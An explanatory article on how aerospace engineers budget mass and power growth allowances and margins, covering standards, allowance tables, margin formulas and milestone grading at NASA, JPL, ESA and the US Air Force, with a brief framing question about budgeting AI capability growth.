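# Mass and power growth allowances in spacecraft and aircraft development, and whether AI capability growth could be budgeted the same way

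## What is a growth allowance, and why do spacecraft and aircraft carry one?

A mass growth allowance is mass that engineers add to their estimate for a part or a whole vehicle to cover the weight it will probably gain before delivery. Spacecraft and aircraft almost always end up heavier than their early designs, so engineers list the expected gain separately in the mass budget and reduce it as the design matures. They budget for growth in electrical power in a similar way. Mass growth varies considerably by type of vehicle. NASA's *JSC Evaluation Of SPS Vol2* (1976) put the average for aircraft at 5 percent, the lowest of all aerospace vehicles, and suggested a 50 percent allowance for a solar power satellite that was still only a concept.

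AI developers have a loosely similar problem, since a model can become more capable after they test it. Whether they could set aside room for that growth in the same way depends on what the aerospace allowance covers and what other reserves cover.

### Why mass has a ceiling

A rocket can put only so much mass into a given orbit. Karpati, Hyde and colleagues, in *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, call this limit a hard breakpoint and contrast it with limits beyond which performance declines gradually. A space telescope that is too heavy for its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn it) moves more slowly between targets and loses a little observing time, but one that is too heavy for its rocket never reaches its orbit. They advise holding a larger allowance where the limit is hard.

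An aircraft that lands vertically has an equally strict mass limit, because its engine thrust has to hold up everything it brings back, including unburnt fuel and unused weapons. On an ordinary airliner, extra mass at first only reduces range or payload, but it becomes a serious problem when the aircraft can no longer fly the routes its maker promised.

Mass becomes a problem well before a satellite reaches the most its launcher can lift. As the satellite gets closer to that limit, Karpati and colleagues write, its developers increasingly sacrifice performance, spend more money or time, or accept more risk to save mass. They add that cancelled satellite programmes are almost always over their mass limits, though they base this on experience and give no count.

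### How one added kilogram brings others

Heavier parts need heavier supports. Karpati and colleagues give the example of a telescope with an estimated mass of 1,000 kg, standing on struts that must weigh 20 percent of whatever they carry, or 200 kg. If the telescope grows to 1,250 kg, the struts must weigh 50 kg more, and whatever holds up the struts must grow too. When they apply this reasoning to the rest of an imaginary instrument, the total is 1,960 kg if the designers size each support for the present estimates. It is 2,189 kg if they size the supports for the masses they expect in the end, before they add any allowance to the total. Adding a single allowance to the lighter design may make its total look right, but the struts would still be too weak.

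Aircraft designers have a number for this effect, the growth factor. Scholz (2024), in *The Aircraft Mass Growth and Reduction Factor*, defines it as the increase in take-off mass divided by the local increase that set it off, once the designers have resized the aircraft to carry the same payload over the same range. Suppose that the empty aircraft and its fuel make up 76 percent of take-off mass. One added kilogram then calls for 0.76 kg more aircraft and fuel to carry it. That addition calls for another 0.58 kg, which calls for another 0.44 kg, and so on. The series adds up to:

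growth factor = 1 / (1 − fuel share − empty share) = 1 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 4.2

This is also the average that Scholz reports for subsonic passenger aircraft. Factors run from 3.1 for the ATR 72, a short-range propeller aircraft, to 15.6 for Concorde. Aircraft with a longer range need a larger share of fuel, which raises the factor. As the two shares together approach 100 percent, the factor approaches infinity, and at 100 percent the design task has no solution.

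The formula probably overstates the effect somewhat, because it holds the empty share constant even though seats and galleys do not grow with the wing. It also applies only while the design can still change. Once the wing and engines exist, resizing them is expensive, so the extra kilogram means less fuel, less payload or worse performance.

### The layers of a mass budget

A mass budget starts with the basic mass, which ISO's *Space systems* (2022) defines as the best engineering estimate of the latest design, with no growth allowance included. Many engineers call it the current best estimate. They then add the mass growth allowance (MGA), the increase they expect in each item given the kind of hardware and how mature its design is. The sum is the predicted mass, a forecast of what the vehicle will weigh at delivery. The mass margin is the difference between the predicted mass and the allowable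 mass, the limit that the builder must not exceed. If the customer also keeps its own reserve, the allowable mass is the most the mission can bear minus that reserve.

MacKenzie and Burgess (2016), in *Satellite Mass Growth*, a study for the US agency that runs the country's spy satellites, give each layer a separate job. With invented figures for a small satellite, the stack looks like this, starting from the bottom:

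| Layer | Mass (kg) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mass | 1,000 | The latest design as it stands |
| + Mass growth allowance | 120 | Immaturity of the design, item by item |
| = Predicted mass | 1,120 | The forecast for delivery |
| + Mass margin | 100 | Omissions, and refinement of existing requirements |
| = Allowable mass | 1,220 | The builder's limit |
| + Customer reserve | 80 | Changes outside the agreed requirements |
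| = Mass limit | 1,300 | The most the mission can bear |

Engineers expect to use the allowance and keep the margin for unforeseen growth. A satellite that has used up its allowance by delivery, but none of its margin, has grown as much as they expected.

Sources differ more on terminology than on arithmetic. ISO uses "contractor limit" for the allowable mass and "mission limit" for the highest limit in the budget. Karpati and colleagues call the allowance "contingency" and would drop the word "reserve" because engineers have used it to mean so many different things. The main US standard is worded for dry mass, the mass of the vehicle without propellant, according to *Mass Properties for Space Systems Standards Development*, a summary in NASA's archive. Engineers have to calculate the propellant separately, and Karpati and colleagues base it on the predicted mass because the rocket engine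 will have to push the vehicle as delivered.

Engineers check the budget at a series of milestones. At authority to proceed (ATP), the customer releases the contractor to start work. The system requirements review (SRR) settles what the vehicle must do. At the preliminary design review (PDR), the team shows that its chosen design can meet those requirements, and at the critical design review (CDR), that the detailed design is ready to build. The system integration review (SIR) comes before the team assembles and tests the vehicle, and the last milestone is launch or delivery. In the schedule records that MacKenzie and Burgess used, the requirements review fell 7 percent of the way from go-ahead to launch, the preliminary review at 22 percent and the critical review at 39 percent, so more than half the schedule remained when the design was nominally finished.

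Not every organisation checks growth allowances at every milestone. The task list in The Aerospace Corporation's *Mass Properties* has reviewers confirm that the contractor can justify its allowances at go-ahead, at the two design reviews and at a review before shipping. NASA's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) recommended clarifying how "authority to proceed", a contracting term, corresponds to the agency's own decision points. When an allowance depends on the milestone, an unclear milestone makes it unclear which allowance applies.

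### Where the growth comes from

Early designs leave out details. The first layout of an electronics box, for example, may show the housing and circuit boards but not the brackets, bolts and cable clamps. Under *MIL-STD-1811 (USAF)* (1991), a U.S. Air Force standard for space vehicles, the current mass already includes an estimate for these undefined details. The growth allowance covers later changes to the design. Karpati and colleagues note that the circuits may not fit the housing as planned, or the box may need more radiation shielding.

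A spacecraft can also gain mass as engineers refine their analysis. They calculate the forces on it several times as their models improve, and NASA's *Load Analyses of Spacecraft and Payloads* (2026) lists preliminary, final and verification cycles. If the loads calculated in a later cycle are higher, some of the structure may need more metal.

Errors of this sort do not cancel out, and *Hypothesis on Weight Growth During the Development Stage of Aircraft* (Herbst, 1968) offers an explanation. When a part is too light to carry its specified load, testing or analysis exposes the problem and the designers strengthen it. Parts that are too heavy still work, so the excess weight often goes unnoticed. Even when engineers notice it, they can remove only some of it. For example, they may slim down an over-strong landing gear late in development, but the structure around it, which they sized for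 the heavier gear, stays heavier than necessary.

Herbst also calculated what happens if designers simply pad their estimates, starting each new aircraft from a project weight raised by the growth of the one before. After many rounds, the growth falls towards zero, but the finished aircraft carries twice as much surplus weight as the first project's surplus and growth combined. This result comes from a sample aircraft and Herbst's own hypothesis about errors, not from measurements, but it points to a real drawback of any allowance. Struts built for a telescope of 1,250 kg, for example, are too heavy if the telescope stays at 1,000 kg. Karpati and colleagues warn that projects with overly cautious margins may give up performance or commit early to expensive lightweight materials unnecessarily.

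Omissions and changed requirements account for the rest. Somebody forgets a component, or the customer asks for another instrument. The U.S. Air Force standard's main distinction is between in-scope and out-of-scope changes. In-scope changes are those the contractor may make to meet the existing design requirements, and the allowance for them compensates for the immaturity of the design. Out-of-scope changes fall outside the current contract, though the customer may want them later. An allowance for changes that nobody has yet specified can be based only on experience from past programmes. The standard describes such changes as "very difficult to predict" and lets the customer leave them out of the allowance. Once somebody has worked out a proposed change, its weight comes from the proposal, but the change remains out of scope until a contract amendment authorises it.

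The 1991 military definition thus covered both in-scope and out-of-scope growth. Later practice is narrower. ISO counts only in-scope changes, and MacKenzie and Burgess assign out-of-scope changes to the customer reserve. Mathews (1994), in *Weight Growth*, had already proposed three sources of growth for satellites: out-of-scope, allocated in-scope and unallocated in-scope. The narrower definition makes it clear who caused an overrun. A contractor whose parts grew under unchanged requirements has used up its own allowance and margin, whereas a customer who adds an instrument has to find the mass outside them.

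### Measurement uncertainty and safety factors

People confuse the allowance with uncertainty in the mass figure itself, which comes from imperfect estimates, weighing errors and manufacturing tolerances. Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018), written for US Air Force satellite contracts, defines the allowance as always positive or zero, while an uncertainty can also be negative. The allowance is never negative because it forecasts how the design will change, and designs usually get heavier.

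Uncertainties and allowances also add up differently. Suppose ten boxes each have an uncertainty of 0.3 kg either way and an allowance of 1 kg. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, so engineers may combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.95 kg for the set. The allowances add up to 10 kg. Weighing a finished box on a better scale reduces the uncertainty, but it doesn't prevent growth if the designers add a bracket next month.

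The other quantity is the structural factor of safety. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines it as a multiplier on limit loads or stresses. The limit load is the greatest load that engineers expect the structure to meet in service. The factor concerns whether a part breaks or buckles, not how heavy the part will become. Karpati and colleagues first add the growth allowance to the mass, then calculate the load from the grown mass, and only then apply the factor, which is 1.4 for the breaking of metal parts under steady loads.

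If engineers skip the first step, any later growth in mass reduces the factor of safety unnoticed. Suppose a bracket must hold a 100 kg box at ten times the force of gravity. The load is 9.8 kilonewtons, and with a factor of 1.4 the bracket must bear 13.7. If the box later grows to 115 kg, the load rises to 11.3 kilonewtons and the real factor drops to about 1.2. Structural engineers also use the term "margin of safety", which is unrelated to mass margin. NASA defines it as the load a part can bear divided by the product of the limit load and the factor of safety, minus one.

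### The standards

The US military wrote the early rules. At the start of the 1990s, MIL-STD-1811 replaced specification MIL-M-38310B, the Department of Defense's *Properties Control Requirements for Missile and Space Vehicles* (1971). The U.S. Air Force intended the new standard to be cited in contracts, which made it binding on the contractor. In August 1998, a notice, the U.S. Air Force's *Mass Properties Control for Space Vehicles* (1998), cancelled the standard and referred users to a handbook, the Department of Defense's *Mass Properties Control for Space Vehicles* (1998), which offers only guidance.

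The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, meanwhile published civilian documents. Its *Guide for Estimating and Budgeting Weight and Power Contingencies for Spacecraft Systems* (1992) set minimum allowances for both weight and electrical power, by stage of development and maturity of design. Its *Recommended Practice for Mass Properties Control for Satellites, Missiles, and Launch Vehicles* (1999) covered mass. AIAA withdrew both in July 2013. By then it had a full standard, S-120, first published as *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2006), which combined the military documents and the 1999 practice. AIAA published a revision, S-120A, under the same title in 2015.

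S-120A has since become the common reference. The Space and Missile Systems Center adopted it with changes in 2018 to replace the old military documents, and the 2020 NASA assessment recommended that the agency require it in procurements. The international standard, ISO 22010, was first published in 2007, and its second edition, from November 2022, refers to the American standard.

The Society of Allied Weight Engineers (SAWE), the professional body for this work, reported in *Standard Available for Public Review* (2019) that a vote that year had reaffirmed S-120A for another five years. That period had run out by June 2025, when AIAA (2025) announced that it had approved a revision project for S-120B and was looking for experts to join the committee. The new edition does not appear to be out yet, since in mid-2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed the 2015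 text, reaffirmed in 2019, as the most recent.

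## How is the mass allowance calculated, and how does it shrink?

Engineers calculate the allowance from the equipment list, which gives the basic mass of every part of the vehicle. They assign each line a percentage based on the kind of hardware and the maturity of its design, convert the percentages to kilograms and add them up. They add this total to the basic mass to get the predicted mass, which they compare with the allowable mass. The percentages fall as the design matures, and the customer or the agency sets the minimum margin, and sometimes the minimum allowance, that should remain at each milestone.

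### From the equipment list to the predicted mass

Maturity here means how well the engineers know the mass. ISO's *Space systems — Mass properties control* (2003), a committee draft of the international standard, distinguishes estimated, calculated and measured masses. An estimated mass comes from sketches or layout drawings, and a calculated one from released drawings or a controlled computer model. A measured mass comes from weighing the part, or from a nearly identical part of known mass. The draft's table of allowances has finer steps than these. Some of its columns, in percent of basic mass:

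| Basis of the mass figure | Electronics under 5 kg | Electronics over 15 kg | Structure | Propulsion | Instrumentation | Wiring harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary sketches | 20–35 | 10–20 | 18–25 | 15–25 | 25–75 | 25–100 |
| Layout, or major change to existing hardware | 15–30 | 5–15 | 10–20 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 15–45 |
| Pre-release drawings, or minor change | 8–20 | 3–12 | 4–15 | 5–15 | 10–25 | 10–25 |
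| Released drawings | 5–10 | 2–10 | 2–6 | 2–7 | 3–5 | 3–10 |
| Existing hardware from another programme | 1–5 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| Weighed flight hardware | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wiring harness has the widest range of allowance percentages. Its cables run between boxes, so nobody knows their length until everything else has been positioned. Small electronics boxes get higher percentages than large ones, probably because an extra bracket adds a larger share to a small box's mass. Customer-supplied equipment gets a zero allowance at every stage, presumably because the customer is responsible for its growth.

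These ranges summarise past programmes from several sources. Under the draft, each contractor must derive percentages from its own record, but may use the table if it has none. The American standard, S-120, had single values instead of ranges. According to MacKenzie and Burgess, its 2006 edition allowed the following for estimated hardware: 20 to 30 percent for electronics, depending on size, 25 percent for structure and 60 percent for the harness. They found that most of these values were lower than the growth they measured.

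With the midpoint of each range in the ISO draft, the list for an invented satellite might look like this:

| Item | Basic mass (kg) | Basis | Allowance (%) | Allowance (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 300 | Layout | 15 | 45 |
| Propulsion | 130 | Existing hardware | 2 | 2.6 |
| Thermal control and batteries | 100 | Layout | 15 | 15 |
| Instrumentation | 100 | Layout | 25 | 25 |
| Electronics, in boxes over 15 kg | 90 | Layout | 10 | 9 |
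| Wiring harness | 40 | Sketches | 62.5 | 25 |
| Total | 760 | | 16 | 121.6 |

The predicted mass is 881.6 kg. The harness makes up 5 percent of the basic mass but a fifth of the allowance. The 16 percent at the bottom is calculated from the lines above it, so it changes when the design changes. If the team replaced the existing propulsion hardware with a new design that it had only sketched, the propulsion allowance would rise from 2.6 kg to 26 kg, and the total allowance would rise to 19 percent even if the basic mass stayed the same.

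NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which builds many of the agency's science satellites, forbids top-down allowances, such as a single percentage added to the whole vehicle. Its *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) instead requires the engineer responsible for each item to set its percentage. The Aerospace Corporation likewise tells reviewers to check that contractors track maturity at the lowest component level. Early concept studies are an exception. In Goddard's design laboratory, Karpati and colleagues accept allowances for whole subsystems or the whole vehicle, because the teams work too fast to debate every item.

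### How the allowance turns into mass

Suppose the 300 kg structure in the list will weigh 345 kg, as its allowance predicts. By the pre-release drawings, the designers have added some of the missing detail, which brings the basic mass to 315 kg. The midpoint allowance for that stage is 9.5 percent, or 30 kg. At released drawings, the basic mass is 332 kg and the allowance is 4 percent, or 13 kg. When the structure is weighed, its basic mass is 345 kg and the allowance is zero. The basic mass has risen by 45 kg while the predicted mass has stayed at 345 kg.

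Real programmes are less regular, as ISO's draft illustrates with a chart of an imaginary one. Mass rises at first because the engineers have little control over it, and they start cutting weight in month 5. From about month 13, the design is mature enough for the allowance to fall steadily. Around month 24, measured masses are available and the lines for basic and predicted mass meet.

Since each item's allowance depends on its maturity, a part that stays at the sketch stage keeps its full percentage however late the programme is. Cost estimators at the US spy satellite agency instead reduce the allowance as the schedule advances. MacKenzie and Burgess explain that the estimators predict total growth at contract award from the share of new design in each unit, then multiply it by the fraction of growth that usually remains at each point in the schedule. This method needs no judgement about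 maturity once work has begun, but it also reduces the allowance for a design that has stalled.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The usual formulas all have basic mass in the denominator:

allowance (%) = 100 × (predicted mass − basic mass) / basic mass

margin (%) = 100 × (allowable mass − predicted mass) / basic mass

allowance plus margin (%) = 100 × (allowable mass − basic mass) / basic mass

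The first two percentages add up to the third if they share a denominator. If the allowable mass is 1,000 kg and the basic mass is 769 kg, the difference of 231 kg is 30 percent of the basic mass but 23 percent of the allowable mass. A fraction of the basic mass can be converted to a fraction of the allowable mass by dividing it by one plus itself: 0.30 / 1.30 = 0.23.

Confusing a percentage of the allowable mass with a percentage of the basic mass can noticeably change the basic mass a design has to meet. If the allowable mass is 1,000 kg, a customer who wants 30 percent of the allowable mass held back is asking for a basic mass of 700 kg, which is 69 kg less than if the 30 percent were taken of the basic mass.

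Karpati and colleagues divide the margin by a third quantity, the predicted mass, and they report much confusion in practice about which mass to divide by. The satellite in the equipment list, with a limit of 1,000 kg, has a margin of 118.4 kg. That is 15.6 percent of its basic mass, 13.4 percent of its predicted mass or 11.8 percent of its allowable mass. If a rule requires more than 15 percent, the satellite passes only if the margin is divided by basic mass. Karpati and colleagues suggested calling the result a "growth margin" when the divisor is the smaller mass and a "resource margin" when it is the larger one.

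The names have not caught on in the newer rules, but dividing by basic mass has. Goddard now does this for mass margins, though it still divides power margins by the power available. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the California laboratory that runs many of NASA's planetary missions, also divides by basic mass in its *JPL Design Principles* (2025), which advises engineers to state their formula whenever they quote a margin.

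### The US Air Force's milestone table

The Space and Missile Systems Center's 2018 tailoring of S-120A has an example table for grading a satellite's mass risk. It grades allowance, margin and their sum as green, yellow or red at five points in development. In each cell below, a percentage above the first number is green, one at or below the second is red, and anything in between is yellow.

| Milestone | Allowance | Margin | Margin if over half the mass is heritage | Allowance plus margin |
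|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP | 15 / 9 | 15 / 10 | 8 / 5.5 | 30 / 19 |
| PDR | 12 / 8 | 9 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 21 / 13 |
| CDR | 7 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 12 / 7 |
| Released design | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1.5 / 1 | 5 / 3 |

For the final, weighed vehicle the allowance is zero and a margin above 1 percent is green.

The sums for go-ahead and the two design reviews are the same as in the 2006 edition of S-120, which also had 27 percent at the system requirements review. The green level drops from 30 to 12 percent by the critical design review, with more than half the schedule still to run.

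A contractor can be penalised for a small allowance, even though it makes the predicted mass look better, because the allowance is based on the maturity of each item. The total therefore shows how mature the contractor believes the design to be, and the Space and Missile Systems Center calls it a strong indicator of design maturity. An allowance of 8 percent at the preliminary design review implies that much of the vehicle already exists or has nearly finished drawings. Few new designs are that far along, so a reviewer should suspect that the contractor has claimed maturity too early.

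A contractor short of margin has a reason to relabel sketches as drawings, because doing so lowers the allowance. Suppose a satellite at the preliminary design review has a basic mass of 820 kg, a limit of 1,000 kg, an allowance of 12.5 percent and therefore a margin of 9.5 percent. If the contractor relabels some sketches and cuts the allowance to 8 percent, the margin rises to 14 percent, although the satellite has not changed. The allowance and margin still add up to 22 percent, and only the allowance's grade changes, from green to red.

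Grades can be misleading for heritage designs. The Center counts parts and assemblies as heritage if their design is unchanged and they can qualify by similarity, which means engineers accept earlier tests of the same design in place of new ones. Such hardware should produce fewer surprises, so the margin can be roughly half as large. But the tailoring has no lower levels for the allowance or for the sum. Suppose 60 percent of a satellite's mass is existing hardware with a 2 percent allowance, and the rest is at the layout stage with 15 percent. Its total allowance is 7.2 percent, which is red at go-ahead even if engineers filled in every entry honestly. A heritage satellite with a 16 percent allowance and a 9 percent margin is green for both but yellow for their sum of 25 percent. Reviewers therefore have to check the equipment list before they draw conclusions from a poor grade.

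### A 1,000 kg satellite at three reviews

The satellite in the equipment list has a basic mass of 760 kg at go-ahead. Suppose that this grows to 820 kg by the preliminary design review and 890 kg by the critical design review, while the allowable mass stays at 1,000 kg. The calculation runs as follows, with percentages of basic mass in brackets:

| | ATP | PDR | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mass (kg) | 760 | 820 | 890 |
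| Allowance (kg) | 121.6 (16%) | 102.5 (12.5%) | 66.75 (7.5%) |
| Predicted mass (kg) | 881.6 | 922.5 | 956.75 |
| Margin (kg) | 118.4 (15.6%) | 77.5 (9.5%) | 43.25 (4.9%) |
| Allowance plus margin (kg) | 240 (31.6%) | 180 (22.0%) | 110 (12.4%) |
| Grade for allowance | Green | Green | Green |
| Grade for margin | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Grade for the sum | Green | Green | Green |

At the critical design review the margin drops from green to yellow, because it is 1.25 kg short of the 44.5 kg (5 percent of 890 kg) that it has to exceed. The designers could restore the green grade by removing little more than 1 kg from the satellite, so the change of colour matters less than the trend in the margin.

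The predicted mass should stay roughly level if the allowance is about right, but here it has risen by 75 kg in two steps. At go-ahead the engineers expected the satellite to gain 121.6 kg by delivery. It has already gained 130 kg, and they now expect another 67 kg. The extra growth has come out of the margin, which has fallen from 118 kg to 43 kg. If the margin keeps shrinking by about 35 kg between reviews, as it did between the last two, almost none will be left at the next one. A manager who looked only at the colours would have seen no warning at the preliminary design review, even though the predicted mass had already risen by 41 kg.

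### The rules at Goddard, JPL and ESA

NASA's two centres set limits only for the margin, on top of whatever allowance the engineers have worked out. Their latest rules date from August 2025 at Goddard and October 2025 at JPL. In percent of basic mass, they compare with the Air Force's green levels as follows:

| | Early milestone | PDR | CDR | Later milestone | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space and Missile Systems Center | over 15 (ATP) | over 9 | over 5 | over 2 (released design) | over 1 (final) |
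| Goddard Space Flight Center | over 15 (SRR) | over 10 | over 5 | over 2 (SIR) | 0 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | 23 (mission definition review) | 12 | 5 | 2 (SIR) | 0 (launch) |

The organisations differ most at the start and agree almost exactly from the critical design review onwards. JPL's first figure, 23 percent, applies at its mission definition review, just before preliminary design begins. It is a percentage of basic mass, and the allowance comes on top; it is unrelated to the 23 percent in the denominator example. JPL gives no figure for earlier phases, but warns that teams need more than 23 percent because they will use some of it before the review. It leaves the amount to the teams and their reviewers. Goddard calls for more than 15 percent at all times before the requirements review, although its design laboratory typically adds 30 percent to the earliest concepts, according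 to Karpati and colleagues.

The 1,000 kg satellite's margin of 9.5 percent at the preliminary design review is green in the Air Force table, but it is half a percentage point below Goddard's minimum and two and a half points below JPL's. At the critical design review, its margin falls just short under all three sets of rules.

JPL counts any reserve that the project holds as part of the allowable mass, so some of its 23 percent margin may be mass that a manager has set aside for new requirements. The others may keep that reserve separate from their margins. JPL does not count reserves held by the launch company.

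The European Space Agency's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012), which covers early studies of its science and Mars missions, bases equipment mass allowances on heritage alone, not on project milestones or the kind of hardware. Engineers add at least 5 percent for off-the-shelf equipment, 10 percent for equipment that needs minor changes and 20 percent for new designs or major changes. The sum is the nominal dry mass. They then add 20 percent of that sum for the whole spacecraft, spread evenly over its modules and listed separately in the mass budget. The second allowance applies to a mass that already includes the first, so the two multiply. An entirely new spacecraft is budgeted at 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times its basic mass, and an entirely off-the-shelf one at 1.05 × 1.2 = 1.26 times.

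The early rules are easier to compare by how heavy a design may be at the start. With an allowable mass of 1,000 kg and an allowance of 16 percent, the basic mass can be about 763 kg under the Air Force's and Goddard's rules, 719 kg under JPL's and 718 kg under ESA's. The European 20 percent and the American 23 percent are thus nearly the same requirement with different denominators. The comparison is approximate because the rules apply at different points in a project.

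The organizations also size propellant differently. The Air Force's contractors calculate it from the predicted dry mass. JPL engineers calculate it from the allowable mass, assuming the spacecraft will grow to its limit, and ESA's early studies similarly include the 20 percent system margin. A spacecraft designed the JPL or ESA way can use its whole margin and still have enough propellant for the mission. Under the Air Force's method, growth beyond the prediction also requires more propellant.

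None of these authorities treats its percentages as universally valid. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory writes that its limits reflect past experience, that they do not guarantee a project enough mass, and that projects do not always use all of it. The limits are meant to start a discussion when a team believes past experience does not apply, for example because it is copying an earlier spacecraft.

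### Who holds the margin

The engineer responsible for an item controls its allowance, but the margin covers the whole vehicle. Goddard holds the margin at mission level for what its rules call "unknown unknowns", instead of giving each subsystem its own, so that the total stays small.

A shared pool can be smaller than the sum of separate margins because subsystems rarely all need extra mass at once. Suppose each of ten subsystems has a one in five chance of needing an extra 10 kg. If every subsystem kept its own 10 kg, the vehicle would carry 100 kg of margin. A shared pool of 40 kg would be enough unless five or more subsystems needed the extra mass, and the chance of that is about 3 percent. This calculation assumes the subsystems grow independently. Growth in one often causes growth in another, so a real pool has to be larger.

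Private reserves also tend to multiply as teams pass figures to each other. Karpati and colleagues describe a study in which the radio engineers added 30 percent to the data rate and chose a bigger radio. The power engineers added 30 percent to that radio's consumption and designed a bigger power system. The thermal engineers sized a radiator for that system's heat and included a temperature margin. The mechanical engineers added their own margin to the radiator's supports, and turning the added mass required bigger reaction wheels. By the end, nobody could easily tell how much of the design was padding. If each quantity rose in proportion to the one before, three successive 30 percent margins would more than double the final quantity.

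Some stacking is right. The telescope's struts, for example, need their own allowance on top of the telescope's. Stacking is wrong when one kind of growth does not cause the other, as when a box gains mass from radiation shielding but uses no more electricity than before. Karpati and colleagues therefore prefer modest, realistic allowances with the rest held as margin, because margin held at the top of the budget is counted only once.

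Karpati and colleagues mention that managers of Cassini, NASA's mission to Saturn, tried an exchange on which the instrument teams could trade their allowances. Trading gave a team a reason to give up spare mass, which it doesn't have when the mass returns to a common pool.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's rules also let management hold a reserve above the margin, equal to the mass left after allocations. If a project has 1,000 kg and allocates 650 kg to the spacecraft and 320 kg to its instruments, the reserve is 30 kg. The reserve can be zero but not negative, since managers cannot allocate more mass than they have. Goddard bans the words "reserve" and "contingency" in connection with mass margins, so engineers from the two centres need to check their terms as well as their formulas.

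### Threats and opportunities

Engineers often know about a possible change before anyone decides to make it. A supplier may need a thicker housing, or a test may show that a bracket can be thinner. The basic mass excludes these possible changes. The Space and Missile Systems Center requires contractors on its most important missions to keep a list of them, divided into threats that would add mass and opportunities that would save it. The list is optional for less critical missions.

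Karpati and colleagues explain that each threat has a size in kilograms and a probability. If a threat occurs, the mass control board formally adds its mass to the basic mass and takes it off the list. The board usually reviews the list together with the project's other risks, because fixing a technical risk often means changing the design in a way that adds mass. They note that opportunities occur less often than threats, so if a team counts on savings to offset its threats, its design will probably end up too heavy.

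In *Mass Properties for Space Systems Standards Development*, the engineer Geoffrey Beech combines the threats and opportunities into a mass forecast. Beech recommends putting the forecast on a single sheet with the basic and predicted masses and the share of mass that is estimated, calculated or measured. One way to combine the threats and opportunities is to multiply each by its probability. At the critical design review, the 1,000 kg satellite might have a one-in-two chance of gaining 12 kg and a one-in-four chance of saving 8 kg. The expected change is 6 − 2 = 4 kg, which raises the forecast from about 957 to 961 kg.

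Such an average can hide the worse outcome. If the threat occurs and the saving does not, the basic mass rises to 902 kg. With the allowance still at 7.5 percent, the margin drops to 30 kg, or 3.4 percent, close to the red level of 3 percent. The sum of allowance and margin falls to 10.9 percent, which changes its rating from green to yellow.

### When an item exceeds its allocation

Managers divide the allowable mass among the subsystems, and often among individual units, giving each an allocation that it must not exceed. They check the predicted mass, which includes the growth allowance, against this allocation, so a part can fail the check while its basic mass is still within the limit. For example, a box with an allocation of 50 kg, a basic mass of 46 kg and an allowance of 10 percent has a predicted mass of 50.6 kg, which is 0.6 kg too high.

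Goddard Space Flight Center expects them to inform the project at that point and start working on the problem, so that the excess does not spread to other parts of the vehicle. According to ISO's draft, engineers usually have to make the item lighter, but managers can sometimes move allocation from a subsystem with mass to spare. Both remedies are cheaper before the preliminary design review, while the designs are still changing. For parts from outside companies, the purchase specification includes the mass limit and, if possible, incentives and penalties. The draft also ties reporting frequency to risk, with monthly reports until the critical design review and quarterly reports afterwards, but weekly reports if mass is critical.

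For its most critical missions, the Space and Missile Systems Center requires the contractor to set up a Mass Properties Control Board if the margin of the whole vehicle is too small or has not been assessed. The board checks the mass records, looks for parts that could be lighter and considers the cost of each saving. The Aerospace Corporation's list of members includes the chief engineer or a representative, the heads of mechanical and electrical engineering, a mass properties engineer and the customer. The customer's presence matters because some savings involve giving up performance.

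A project can continue after falling short of the required margin percentage at a review. At JPL, a team with a plan to recover the margin by the next milestone doesn't need a waiver, but it must report the shortfall before the review and defend its plan there. A team without such a plan has to justify the risk in writing, and a standard waiver requires approval from nine officials, including the project manager and the laboratory's chief engineer. Goddard asks the project's technical authority to explain any departure and report it at the major reviews.

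Some projects enforce their limits more strictly. Interplanetary missions may use nearly everything their rocket can lift, and Karpati and colleagues observe that such missions sometimes accept smaller allowances and margins and make up for them with very careful planning. A few add "no fly" rules, which keep equipment on the ground if it exceeds its allocation.

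## How is growth in power demand budgeted, before and after delivery?

Engineers budget electrical power much as they budget mass, with an estimate for every item, an allowance for growth and a margin for the whole spacecraft. However, while the mass a rocket can lift stays the same however long development takes, the power available to a spacecraft falls during the mission as its solar panels and batteries age. Operators can also save power by switching equipment off, but they can't reduce mass this way. Engineers therefore check the power budget separately for each operating mode, and NASA's centres still require a power margin at launch, when the required mass margin is zero.

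### How engineers build a power budget

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory defines the basic load as the current estimate of the power the equipment draws in a given mode, such as cruise, science or safe mode. Safe mode is the stripped-down state a spacecraft enters in an emergency. Engineers set a growth allowance for each line of the equipment list, as they do for mass. The predicted load is the sum of the basic load, these allowances and the power lost in cables and voltage conversion.

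On the supply side the allowance is subtracted, because estimates of supply tend to fall as the design matures. Fewer solar cells may fit on a panel than the designers assumed, for example, or the cells may need thicker cover glass. The calculation is:

predicted load = basic load + losses + growth allowance

predicted supply = basic supply − reduction allowance

margin (%) = 100 × (predicted supply − predicted load) / basic load

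Neither allowance covers ageing. Engineers calculate the effects of radiation and wear separately and include them in the basic end-of-mission figures. Brief peaks in demand, which determine cable size, get no allowance either, because engineers already estimate them for the worst case.

An invented planetary spacecraft at its preliminary design review might have this budget, with the supply as it will be at the end of the mission:

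| Power (W) | Science | Sending data | Safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and attitude control | 180 | 180 | 110 |
| Instruments | 260 | 60 | 0 |
| Radio | 40 | 220 | 60 |
| Heaters | 80 | 130 | 190 |
| Basic load | 560 | 590 | 360 |
| + Losses | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| + Growth allowance (10%) | 56 | 59 | 36 |
| = Predicted load | 646 | 679 | 416 |
| Basic supply | 800 | 800 | 475 |
| − Reduction allowance | 25 | 25 | 15 |
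| = Predicted supply | 775 | 775 | 460 |
| Margin | 129 | 96 | 44 |
| Margin (% of basic load) | 23.0 | 16.3 | 12.2 |

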